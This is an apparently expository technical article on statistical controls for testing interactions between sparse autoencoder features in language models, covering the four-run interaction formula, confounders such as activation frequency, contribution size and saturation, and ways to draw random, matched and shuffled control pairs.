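# Random and Matched Control Pairs for Testing Feature Interactions in Language Models

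## What it means to say that two features interact

A control pair is a pair of features in a language model that nobody has proposed as related. Researchers score control pairs the same way as a candidate pair, which they suspect is related, and check whether the candidate scores unusually high. This practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by analyzing its internals. The field does not seem to have an agreed protocol for these comparisons, and individual studies each use only some of the steps a full protocol would include.

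### Features, ablation and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network rewrites this list, and the list at a given layer is called the activation. A single number in the activation rarely has a clear meaning. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than the list has entries, so each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations instead of a single entry.

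A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to recover those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs on small Pythia models. The encoder turns an activation into coefficients, one for each entry in a dictionary, and sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its entry's vector, called the decoder direction, and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error between this sum and the original activation, plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty keeps most coefficients at zero on any given token. A feature is one dictionary entry. It fires on a token when its coefficient there is above zero, and its contribution is that coefficient times its decoder direction.

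Ablating a feature means removing its contribution and letting the rest of the model run. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes, and when they ablated it, the largest drop was in the logit for "s". A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before it turns scores into probabilities. Steering instead adds a feature's direction or strengthens it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of China while ablating a group of China features and amplifying a group of Nigeria features, and the model answered "Abuja".

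Ablation has variants that are not interchangeable, so a candidate pair and its controls need the same one. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, subtract the chosen features' contributions from the model's own activation and leave everything else alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Deng and colleagues replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE's reconstruction error also affects their runs.

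### Four claims under one name

Papers call two features related on at least four different grounds.

Co-activation means that the features fire together. Deng and colleagues link features in adjacent layers when their coefficients have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of one prompt. This threshold can be easy to reach, since two features that each fire once in the prompt, on the same token, have a correlation of exactly 1. The links only identify candidate groups of features, which Deng and colleagues then ablate. Ablating most groups changed the output rather little, but typically two or three groups per prompt had a markedly larger effect.

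Raw co-activation also depends on how often each feature fires, and some measures correct for this. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two features occur together than expected by chance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits a statistical model in which one set of terms accounts for the firing rates and another represents the direct link between each pair. Even with these corrections, co-activation does not establish a causal link. Two features can also be closely related even if they never fire together. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes SAEs in which a general feature ("starts with S") does not fire whenever a specific one ("short") does, because the specific feature's direction has absorbed the general one.

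Geometric similarity is the cosine between two decoder directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that cosine and co-activation do not constrain each other, even when the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. Two features can share a direction and fire on entirely different inputs (cosine 1, co-activation 0), or point at right angles and always fire in proportion (cosine 0, co-activation 1). In trained models, however, the two measures are often correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) traces the arrangement of features for the months of the year to how those features co-occur.

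A high cosine is some evidence of a causal effect, but filtering by cosine misses many effects. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-160M for triples in which a feature already present and a feature written by the current layer together predict a third, target feature. Ablating the newly written feature had a strong effect in 14.5% of 262,735 triples, and in 70.2% of those where that feature's cosine with the target was at least 0.7. But in 88.0% of all the strong triples, neither source feature had a cosine that high with the target. The corresponding figure in Gemma-3-4B was 53.6%, though only the top-ranked candidates were checked. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) identifies a more basic problem, which is that a feature can have exactly the right decoder direction, and so an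 excellent cosine, but no effect because the encoder almost never selects it.

Two features share downstream computation when later parts of the model take input from both, and researchers can determine this largely from the weights. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) does this for crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct several layers with one dictionary. For each token and each neuron in a layer, the method finds the feature that drives the neuron most strongly. It then scores every other feature by how strongly it feeds the same neuron, scaled by the size of the neuron's output weights. High-scoring pairs need not have similar meanings, whereas pairs with high cosine similarity were mostly near-duplicates.

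Even so, two features can feed the same neuron and never interact. The neurons in that derivation output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. If both features push a neuron's input further into the positive range, their effects on its output add. The score comes from an upper bound on the error of treating features separately, so it shows where an interaction could arise but not whether one does.

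The word "interaction" properly fits the claim of a non-additive joint effect, meaning that the two features together change the output by more or less than the sum of what each does alone. This is the only claim that requires running the model with the features switched on and off in combination.

### The four-run formula

Choose an output, say the logit of one token, and measure it in four runs that differ only in which of features *i* and *j* are present:

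interaction(*i*, *j*) = output with both − output with only *i* − output with only *j* + output with neither

This is the two-feature case of the general formula in Ma and colleagues. The last term is there because each of the other three runs includes the baseline, and without it the subtraction would remove the baseline once too often. Here are two invented pairs, with logits for the same token:

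| Run (invented values) | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only *i* | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Only *j* | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Both | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Interaction | +1.2 | −0.7 |

In the synergy column the features add 0.5 and 0.3 on their own, which predicts a joint gain of 0.8. The actual gain is 2.0, and the excess is 1.2. In the redundancy column they add 1.0 and 0.9 but only 1.2 together, so most of what one supplies the other had supplied already. (For features that lower the logit the signs swap, and overlapping effects give a positive number.)

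It is easy to swap the labels "synergy" and "redundancy" when working from ablations. In the synergy column, starting with both features present, removing *i* lowers the output by 1.7, removing *j* lowers it by 1.5, and removing both lowers it by 2.0. The joint drop is smaller than the 3.2 total of the separate drops, so the synergy looks like redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a biology model, reports that for all 20 pairs in an earlier experiment, ablating two features together had less effect than the separate ablations summed, and classes this as redundancy. If those effects are plain drops in an output, the four-run formula would give the pairs the same sign as the synergy column. Reporting the four outputs is therefore safer than reporting the label.

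An interaction between two features reflects a nonlinear step after the intervention. The SAE decoder only adds the features' contributions, and Ma and colleagues show that if everything after the intervention were affine (multiplication by fixed weights plus a constant), the individual effects would account for the joint effect exactly. The nonlinear step may lie in the output chosen for measurement, such as cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of prediction error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that split the contributions of 50 features in Pythia-1.4B into two perpendicular parts. Summed over features, removing each part separately raised the loss by 0.564 and 2.347 nats, a total of 2.911, while removing the whole contributions raised it by 2.676. Because cross-entropy is itself nonlinear, a gap like this can appear even if the two parts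 do not interact inside the model.

The score also depends on which other features are present. Ma and colleagues use 16 features per prompt, which leaves 14 others around any pair and 2^14 = 16,384 possible backgrounds. Their pairwise terms average over these backgrounds. If the ablation covers only a single token on which *j* does not fire, the score is always zero, because there is nothing to remove. That kind of test therefore requires the two features to co-activate, but their co-activation is not evidence of what the score will be.

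Droste and colleagues rank their triples with an observational version. They take the target feature's average strength when both source features, *i* and *j*, fire, subtract its average when *i* fires and its average when *j* fires, and add its overall average. They then divide the result by the target's standard deviation. This takes little compute because it needs no interventions. But the average for "*i* fires" includes tokens on which *j* also fires, so the terms do not isolate the four conditions.

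### Why a score needs controls

A candidate pair's score of +1.2, as in the table, does not by itself show whether the pair is special, because some interaction is normal. Ma and colleagues tested 57 combinations of model, layer and task, and in every one, individual feature effects left some of the variation in output unexplained for the typical prompt. At the main layers of three models, the unexplained share ran from about 1.5% to 8%. When they steered Llama-3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published features, the share was 64%, and adding pairwise terms reduced it to 39%. When they replaced the rest of the model with a linear readout, the same procedure returned zero to numerical precision, so the unexplained variation is not an artefact of the method.

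The candidate's score should therefore be compared with the scores of pairs without the proposed relation, rather than with zero. The null hypothesis is that the candidate scores no differently from those pairs. To test this, researchers draw controls from an eligible pool, the features or pairs that pass the same entry rules as the candidate. A random control is drawn without regard to whether it resembles the candidate. A matched control is chosen to resemble the candidate on properties that affect the score but are not the claimed relation, such as how often each feature fires. The scores of all the controls form the control distribution. The candidate stands out if nearly all controls score within 0.1 of zero, but not if they often score above 1.2.

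The number of possible pairs makes this more pressing. Deng and colleagues use SAEs with 16,384 features per layer, which gives 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 = 134,209,536 pairs per layer. A score that only one unrelated pair in a million reaches would still turn up about 134 times. A search of the whole dictionary will therefore find striking scores even among unrelated pairs, so it also needs a correction for the number of pairs tested.

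Interpretability researchers have used comparisons of this kind before. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes, which are classifiers that read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags. One probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about the activations. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision. They randomised the classifier's weights and found that some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, still produced much the same picture.

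Both designs drew criticism for the choice of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed random tag creates a task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's outcome depends on the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) comes close to a matched control. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's chain of reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers still beat it.

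## What raises a pair's score when nothing special links the features

Position in a chain of reasoning is a confounder, a property that changes a score without being part of the relation under test. Feature pairs have several confounders, some of which mainly affect how often two features fire together, while others mainly affect the interaction score from the four-run formula.

### How often the features fire

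Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 tokens, in which feature *i* fires on 1% of tokens and feature *j* on 2%. If they fire independently, they should coincide on

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 200 tokens.

A raw count of 200 is therefore no evidence of a relation. Common features tend to rank highest by raw count because they have more chances to occur together.

The usual fix is to divide the observed count by the expected one (the logarithm of this ratio is pointwise mutual information), but then rare pairs can score high by luck. Two features that each fire on 0.01% of tokens should coincide 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.01 times. In practice they coincide zero times (a ratio of 0) or once (a ratio of 100). The chance of at least one coincidence is only about 1%, but a dictionary of 16,384 features this rare has 134 million pairs, so about 1.3 million would reach a ratio of 100 or more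 by luck. By contrast, the common pair's count has a standard deviation of about 14, so chance alone would move its ratio outside 0.86 to 1.14 only about 5% of the time.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) described this problem in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They correlated features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens, and warned that correlations based on fewer than about ten co-activations might be spurious.

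One check is to see whether a score simply tracks co-occurrence. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, ran this check on an SAE with an unusual decoder. Besides adding up the features' contributions, the decoder adds terms for the products of two or three coefficients. The strength of the product term for a pair is

B(*i*, *j*) = λ × ‖C(u_i ∗ u_j)‖

where u_i and u_j are short learned vectors (64 numbers each in GPT-2 small), ∗ multiplies them entry by entry, C maps the result back to the space of activations, and λ is a learned scale. Across a million web texts, B had a correlation of 0.06 with the number of tokens on which both features fired. For an ordinary SAE, which has no such weights, Koromilas and colleagues used the covariance of the two coefficients instead, and this had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

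The 0.82 is unsurprising, since the covariance of two sparse coefficients comes mostly from the tokens on which both fire. The 0.06 is decent evidence that B is not just a frequency count, but it does not rule out other confounders. Doubling u_i doubles B(*i*, *j*) for every *j*, so a feature with a large vector can appear to interact strongly with everything. Also, all 16,384 features share the same 64 interaction modes, so a pair that never fired together in training still gets a B from weights shaped by other pairs. Koromilas and colleagues are particularly interested in pairs with a high B and low co-occurrence, whose own co-activations did the least to train the weight.

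GPT-4o-mini also rated whether such pairs make sense. Given each feature's top tokens and sentences in which both features fire, it scored how well the sentences matched the composite concept. Of 70,000 pairs with a non-negligible B, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. Judging whether 12% is high would require the rate for co-active pairs with a negligible B. A steering experiment improved the target word's rank in 230 of 324 cases compared with no steering, but it added only the two features' ordinary decoder directions, so it does not test the product term.

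### Scores that are mostly zeros

Rare features cause a further problem when the corpus is small. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest coefficient at which steering a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and tried to predict it. One candidate predictor was co-activation, defined as a feature's average correlation with the features it fires alongside most, over 99 prompts.

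In Gemma-2 9B this predictor seemed to work, with a rank correlation of +0.328 (p = 0.004) across 75 features. But 59 of the 75 never fired on the 99 prompts, and so had a co-activation of exactly zero. Statisticians call such a measure zero-inflated. The correlation was largely a comparison of features that had fired with features that hadn't, which is a fact about activation frequency. Among the 16 features that did fire, Khan and colleagues found no significant relation (p = 0.38). Sixteen features are too few to show that co-activation is useless as a predictor, but the original correlation clearly should not count in its favour. (It is odd that so many features stayed silent, since the selection step was supposed to favour features that fire more on prompts from this same pool than on neutral text.)

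This affects pairs more than single features, because both members have to fire. If the 99 prompts had 20 tokens each, two independent features, one active on 1% of tokens and the other on 2%, would fire on the same token about 0.4 times on average. Most pairs would score zero, and any pair that scored above zero would look exceptional.

### How large the contributions are

The four-run interaction score grows with the size of the features' contributions, even though computing it doesn't involve counting coincidences. A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function using its slope and curvature at a point, shows why it grows.

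Let *a* be the activation with neither feature present, and F(*a*) the output that the model produces from it. Let d_i and d_j be the two contributions, g the vector of first derivatives of F at *a*, and H the matrix of second derivatives. For a small change *v*,

F(*a* + *v*) ≈ F(*a*) + g·*v* + ½ *v*ᵀH*v*

Now set *v* to d_i, to d_j and to d_i + d_j, and put the results into the four-run formula. The F(*a*) terms cancel. So do the g terms, because the slope part of the joint run is exactly the sum of the slope parts of the single runs. The curvature part of the joint run is

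½ (d_i + d_j)ᵀH(d_i + d_j) = ½ d_iᵀHd_i + ½ d_jᵀHd_j + d_iᵀHd_j

and the single runs remove the first two terms on the right. What remains is

interaction(*i*, *j*) ≈ d_iᵀHd_j

Doubling one feature's contribution roughly doubles the interaction score, and doubling both roughly quadruples it, for example from 0.1 to 0.4, even if the features relate to each other in the same way as before. So if a study picks candidate features for their large effects and compares them with typical features from the dictionary, the candidates will tend to score higher just because their effects are larger.

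The fourfold rule holds for small contributions and smooth outputs. It can fail for neurons that cut off negative input, like those behind the crosscoder scores. Suppose such a neuron's input starts at 0, *i* adds 1 to it and *j* subtracts 1. The neuron's output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with only *i*, 0 with only *j* and 0 with both, so the interaction is −1. Doubling both contributions only doubles the interaction, to −2. Dividing a score by the product of the two sizes is therefore not always the right correction.

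### The crosscoder metric

Size and rarity both affect the metric in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, which scores how strongly one feature feeds a neuron that another feature dominates. For a given token and a neuron *k* at which *i* is the dominant feature, the formula is

I(*i*, *j*) = (‖w_k‖ / N) × |u_j m_jk|

Here w_k is the neuron's vector of output weights, u_j is *j*'s coefficient on this token, m_jk is how strongly *j*'s decoder direction feeds the neuron, and N is a constant that makes layers comparable. No term on the right-hand side measures *i*, which matters only by being dominant. A feature *j* with large contributions therefore scores high with whichever partner dominates.

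The published rankings suggest that this matters in practice. The main experiments use a small model trained on children's stories and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. In the ordinary crosscoder, all 20 of the highest-scoring pairs contain feature 562, which an automated explanation links to negative or conflict-driven dialogue. Its partners include features for "She" at the start of a sentence, the article "a" and the verb "play". Feature 562 probably has large contributions almost everywhere, whether as the dominant feature or the runner-up, rather than a special relationship with each of these partners. A second version, trained with a penalty that concentrates each neuron's input on one feature, gives a more varied list.

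To rank pairs, the researchers computed the metric on 10,000 tokens and averaged each pair's score over its non-zero values only. Two invented pairs show what this does:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a non-zero score | 1 | 1,000 |
| Mean score on those tokens | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mean over all 10,000 tokens | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

A's score is five times B's when we average over non-zero values, but B's is 200 times A's when we average over all tokens. Either average can be reasonable, since the first measures how strong the interaction is when it occurs and the second measures how much of it there is in total. But the non-zero average is much noisier for rare pairs. Suppose A and B drew their scores from the same distribution. A's average would be a single draw, whereas B's would be the mean of 1,000 draws, with a standard error about 32 times smaller (the square root of 1,000).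 In a ranking of more than a million pairs, most of the top pairs would be ones like A that happened to get one high draw.

A sample of random pairs would show how much luck and size raise the scores, but the paper doesn't report one in its main text or appendices. It instead compares the metric's top 20 pairs with the top 20 by cosine similarity. The two lists share only one pair in the crosscoder with the penalty and none in the ordinary crosscoder. The metric therefore clearly measures something other than cosine similarity, but this comparison doesn't show whether its top pairs score higher than luck and size would produce.

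### Near-duplicate features

The one pair on both lists is also the highest-scoring pair by the interaction metric. It consists of a feature for "liked" and a feature for "loved", with a cosine of 0.90. (The paper gives its interaction score as 0.0030 in one table and 0.0983 in another, apparently for the same crosscoder.)

Near-duplicates can also score high on the four-run formula, as the Taylor result shows. If *j* points the same way as *i*, then d_j = c·d_i for some number c, and the interaction is about c × d_iᵀHd_i, where d_iᵀHd_i is the curvature of the output along d_i. Adding the same feature twice would produce the same kind of interaction. So when an SAE splits one concept into two similar features, the pair will show an interaction if the output curves along their shared direction, even though the model may use them as one.

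The effect on co-activation is less predictable. Near-duplicates may fire on the same words, or they may divide a word's contexts between them and rarely fire together.

### Saturation

An output saturates when it approaches a limit and further pushes have less effect. Probabilities do this near 0 and 1. Suppose two invented features each add 2 to the log-odds of a word, meaning the logarithm of the probability that it comes next divided by the probability that it doesn't. Together they add exactly 4, so in log-odds they have no interaction at all. In probabilities they do:

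| Log-odds with neither feature | Neither | Only *i* | Only *j* | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.280 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.280 |

The same two features look redundant on one prompt and synergistic on another, depending only on the output word's starting probability. Pooling prompts could therefore produce an average score that indicates redundancy, synergy, or no interaction.

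Measuring in log-odds removes this source. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) preferred log-odds to probabilities partly because effects are more likely to add up at the extremes. But saturation inside the model remains. For example, an attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over earlier tokens, so once one feature has drawn nearly all of it to one token, a second feature that points to the same token can add very little. Saturation affects features with large separate effects the most, which is another reason effect size matters.

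### Shared tokens and positions

The calculation that gave 200 expected coincidences treats all tokens as interchangeable, but features usually fire on some kinds of tokens much more than others. Suppose commas make up 5% of the 1,000,000 tokens, and two features each fire on a fifth of the commas and nowhere else. Each feature is then active on 1% of all tokens, so the simple calculation predicts 100 coincidences. If the features fire independently among the 50,000 commas, they will coincide about 50,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2,000 times. That is 20 times the prediction, and the counts are too large for chance to explain the difference. The relation is real, but it shows only that both features fire on commas. A more specific claim about the pair would have to be tested against other pairs of comma features.

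Two features that fire only near the start of a document will often fire together, whatever they represent. Repeated text also inflates counts. If the same footer appears on 50 web pages, one coincidence in it is counted 50 times, so it is worth counting documents as well as tokens.

The top five pairs from the crosscoder with the penalty include two comma features, two features for "to" before a verb, and two features for story openings such as "Once upon a time". This is relevant to the cluster test, which was used as evidence that the metric captures meaningful structure. In that test, an algorithm used the interaction scores at one layer to sort the 1,536 features into 73 clusters. GPT-4o then saw up to five explanations of features from one cluster and had to pick which of five further explanations came from the same cluster. The other four were for random features in other clusters.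 It picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The clusters do have themes, but so does a cluster of comma features, and a judge can easily match one comma explanation to five others. This makes guessing a weak baseline. A better baseline would be the same test on clusters built from co-activation counts or cosine similarity, which would show whether the interaction scores add anything.

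### Crosstalk

Steering or ablating one feature rarely affects only that feature. Gemma-2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so the 16,384 decoder directions of a typical SAE cannot all be at right angles to each other. If two directions have a cosine of c, adding α times one also moves the activation by about α × c along the other. The features Khan and colleagues studied at layer 20 of this model had a mean cosine of about 0.19 with their 50 nearest neighbours. A push of 10 along one feature therefore moves the activation by about 1.9 along a typical neighbour.

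These side effects seem to change behaviour. In Gemma-2 9B, features in more crowded neighbourhoods needed smaller coefficients to raise the refusal rate, with a rank correlation of −0.546. The neighbours of the easily steered features were also about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal feature as the neighbours of the hard ones, which suggests that the neighbours contributed to the effect. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1 8B (−0.16 to −0.27), and in Qwen3-8B it disappeared among the features that responded to steering. Where it holds, the joint effect of two crowded features comes partly from neighbours that the pair score does not include.

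Some crosstalk occurs even between features whose directions don't overlap. Many language models rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer, so a large contribution from any feature slightly shrinks the influence of all the others. This can produce a small interaction between features that have nothing else in common. The crosscoder metric does not include this step because it was derived only for the layers of neurons.

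Mueller and colleagues conclude that the SAE features they tested in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B act on separate subspaces (sets of directions that do not overlap) but still affect one another's concepts. Their test sentences came from an artificial grammar that gave each one a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each concept, they chose the feature with the largest estimated effect, set it to five times its maximum, and used probes on the final layer to see which concepts changed. In 11 of 12 settings, a feature's effect on its own concept averaged 0.25 to 0.33 of its combined effect on the others. When they steered two features at once, though, the change in log-odds was close to the sum of the separate changes, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00 (1 would be a perfect match).

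These findings are compatible because whether steering *i* shifts *j*'s concept is a separate question from whether *i*'s effect changes when *j* is also on. In this experiment, a score measuring the shift in *j*'s concept would be high for many unrelated pairs, while the four-run score, which measures the change in *i*'s effect, would be close to zero relative to the separate effects. I would put less weight on the inference from additive effects to separate subspaces, since the effects of two features with the same direction would also add up if everything downstream were linear. The separate effects are also large at five times the maximum, so R² could be near 1 even with interactions that are small only relative to those effects.

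### Confounders and what to measure

| Confounder | Scores it affects | Measurable property |
|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | Raw co-activation counts (higher for common features); ratios and mutual information (extreme for rare ones) | Each feature's activation frequency; expected number of coincidences |
| Few co-active tokens | Averages over non-zero values; correlations on small corpora | Number of tokens, and of documents, on which both features fire |
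| Contribution size | Four-run interaction; covariance; crosscoder metric | Typical coefficient when active, times the length of the decoder direction |
| One feature that scores high with everything | Crosscoder metric; PolySAE's interaction weights | The feature's average score across all its partners |
| Near-duplicate directions | Four-run interaction; crosscoder metric; sometimes co-activation | Cosine between the two decoder directions |
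| Saturation | Four-run interaction, especially in probabilities | Output with neither feature; separate effect of each feature |
| Shared tokens or positions | Co-activation; crosscoder metric; judges' ratings of meaning | Which tokens and positions each feature fires on |
| Crosstalk | Steering effects; four-run interaction | Mean cosine with the nearest decoder directions; effects on unrelated outputs |

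## Drawing random control pairs

What a comparison with random control pairs can show depends largely on the eligible pool that the controls come from.

### The procedure

A workable order of steps is:

1. Fix the pair score. This covers the output, the kind of ablation, the token positions and the way of averaging over prompts. It also covers the sign, since synergy and redundancy pull the four-run score in opposite directions.
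2. Fix the entry rules, the conditions a feature or pair must meet to be in the study at all. Typical rules set the layer, a minimum number of tokens on which both features fire, and a maximum activation frequency.
3. Build the eligible pool by applying the rules to the whole dictionary.
4. Take the candidate pairs out of the pool.
5. Draw the control pairs with a recorded random seed, skipping repeats.
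6. Score them on the same prompts and with the same code as the candidates.

The rules for which features enter the control pool need the most care. Every filter the candidates passed, including informal ones, should also apply to the controls, except for the proposed relation itself. For example, if a researcher browsed only features with a clear automated explanation, the pool should contain only such features.

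Removing more pairs from the pool after scoring, because they score high and look related, is a mistake because it artificially lowers the rank p-value. This p-value is one plus the number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate, divided by one plus the total number of controls. If 30 of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 31/1,000 = 0.031. Deleting 27 of those 30 would lower it to 4/973 = 0.004. Leaving a few real interactions in the pool makes the test slightly too strict, which is a safer error than making it too lenient.

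Using the same prompts for the candidate and control pairs can also cause problems, because researchers often choose prompts on which the candidate features fire strongly, and most other features may be inactive on them. One solution is to use only control features that fire on those prompts. Another is to choose separate prompts for each pair by a single rule, such as taking the 50 texts on which both features fire most strongly. This keeps more features in the pool, but the prompts then differ in other ways, including how close the output is to saturation. If the candidate was noticed because of its score on some set of prompts, that score is partly luck, so both the candidate and the controls need fresh prompts.

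### Controls from the whole dictionary

The most common mistake is probably to compare active, influential candidates with random pairs from the whole dictionary. If only 16 in 75 features fired on the prompts, as in the refusal study by Khan and colleagues, both features would be active in only about (16/75)² = 4.6% of random pairs. All the other pairs would have an interaction score of exactly zero.

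Suppose 999 such controls include about 50 pairs with two active features, and a candidate's absolute score is the median for active pairs. Around 25 controls score at least as high, so the rank p-value is 26/1,000 = 0.026, and an ordinary active pair would look statistically significant. Restricting the pool to active features fixes this, but influential candidates would still have an advantage because their contributions are larger.

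In the co-activation study by Deng and colleagues, a feature is eligible if it is among the five most active in its layer on at least one token of the prompt and fires on no more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. A 30-token prompt can therefore supply at most 150 eligible features per layer, or 0.9% of the 16,384 in the dictionary. Most features drawn at random from the full dictionary would be inactive on the prompt, so almost any group of eligible features would have a larger effect.

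The main text of the study reports no control with random features or random pairs. Instead, it compares each group of co-active features with the other groups from the same prompt, and compares steering with whole groups to steering with the single most influential feature. On questions about countries, steering with groups succeeded in 96% of cases for changing the country, 93% for changing the fact requested and 90% for changing both, against 83%, 83% and 75% for single features. The study also tested for side effects by ablating the country groups, and accuracy was still 93% on translation and 100% on verb tasks.

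These comparisons don't isolate the effect of co-activation. The other groups from the same prompt passed the same entry rules, but they are co-active too. The advantage over single features could come partly from intervening on more features at once. A suitable random control would replace each group with features drawn at random from the same prompt's pool, keeping the number per layer the same and ignoring correlations. Random groups would be very unlikely to make the model answer "Abuja" to a question about China, so the steering results would probably still stand. The effect of ablating random groups is less predictable, so the control would be most useful for the ablation results.

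### Three kinds of draw

Once the pool exists, there are at least three ways to form pairs from it.

The simplest control pair is two features drawn at random. The null hypothesis is that the candidate pair scores no differently from an arbitrary eligible pair. Controls and candidates share only the eligibility rules, so a candidate can beat these controls because of one of its features alone. Almost any pair containing the crosscoder's feature 562 might do so.

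Researchers can instead keep feature *i* from the candidate pair (*i*, *j*) and draw a random partner for it. The null hypothesis is that *i* scores no differently with *j* than with an arbitrary eligible partner. Every control pair contains *i*, so the controls match the candidate pair on *i*'s activation frequency, its contribution size and any tendency to score high with every partner. Researchers also need to repeat the test with *j* kept and *i* replaced, because *j* may be the feature with that tendency.

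Given a list of candidate pairs, researchers can also keep the first feature of each pair and randomly shuffle the second features among the pairs. The controls then contain exactly the same features as the candidates, and the null hypothesis is that the pairing makes no difference. This works best as a test of the whole list, for example of its mean score, because each feature has few possible new partners. Twenty candidate pairs with no features in common give 20 × 19 = 380 possible shuffled pairs, but only 19 for any one first feature.

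An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a pair's score is the product of its two features' sizes, so that no pair has a special relation. If the candidate features all have size 3 and the other features in the pool have size 1, each candidate pair scores 9.

| Draw | Null hypothesis | What it preserves | Typical control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random features | The candidate is like any eligible pair | The entry rules | 1 × 1 = 1 |
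| One candidate feature, random partner | *i* scores the same with *j* as with any eligible partner | Everything about the feature kept | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Shuffled partners | It makes no difference which candidate feature goes with which | The full list of candidate features | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The candidates easily beat the first two kinds of control. Keeping *j* instead of *i* doesn't make the control harder to beat, because the replacement is always a small feature. Only the comparison with shuffled pairs shows that the candidate pairings aren't special.

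Shuffling can fail too. If one candidate pair has sizes 5 and 5 and another has sizes 1 and 1, they score 25 and 1, with a mean of 13. After the pairs swap partners, both score 5. The candidates have a higher mean score only because large features were paired with large ones. Shuffling also tends to break up co-activation. If one pair concerns cooking and another tax law, the cooking feature and the tax feature may never fire on the same token, which alone would make their score zero, so it helps to report how many shuffled pairs still pass the entry rules.

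Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used shuffled partners to test whether features are equivalent in the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer, each from a different random seed, and matched every feature in one SAE to a feature in another by decoder direction. Li then tested whether ablating a feature and ablating its match changed the encoder's output in the same way. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the first feature. Because the two features were ablated separately, the test does not show whether they interact.

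For the shuffled control, Li took 128 features in each of three settings and their matches in four other SAEs, which makes 512 pairs per setting. Of these, 54, 230 and 356 passed. Li then gave each feature the match of another feature, using three different shuffles, which makes 1,536 pairs per setting. None of them passed in any setting. Li added this control after seeing the main results, and points out that it changes only the matching and so doesn't isolate any effect of SAE training. (SAEs with random directions, which Li also tried, are a control for that.)

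None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, which is a clear result, but the control was easy to beat. A pair fails if the second change is less than 0.5 or more than 1.5 times the size of the first, regardless of direction. Matched features probably tend to have effects of similar size, but shuffled features may not, so some shuffled pairs may have failed on size alone. Two unrelated features will also usually push the output in different directions. Pairing each feature with its second-closest counterpart in the other SAE would be a harder test of whether the particular match matters.

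### Importance within a shared pool

A strict entry rule makes candidates and controls more alike, but not necessarily equal. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) conclude roughly that it does make them equal in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*. Their study concerns interactions, but its features are image patches and text tokens, not SAE features. The models are classifiers that combine two inputs, such as a film's poster and plot summary, to make a prediction, such as the film's genre. Part of each classifier specialises in synergy between the inputs and another part in redundancy.

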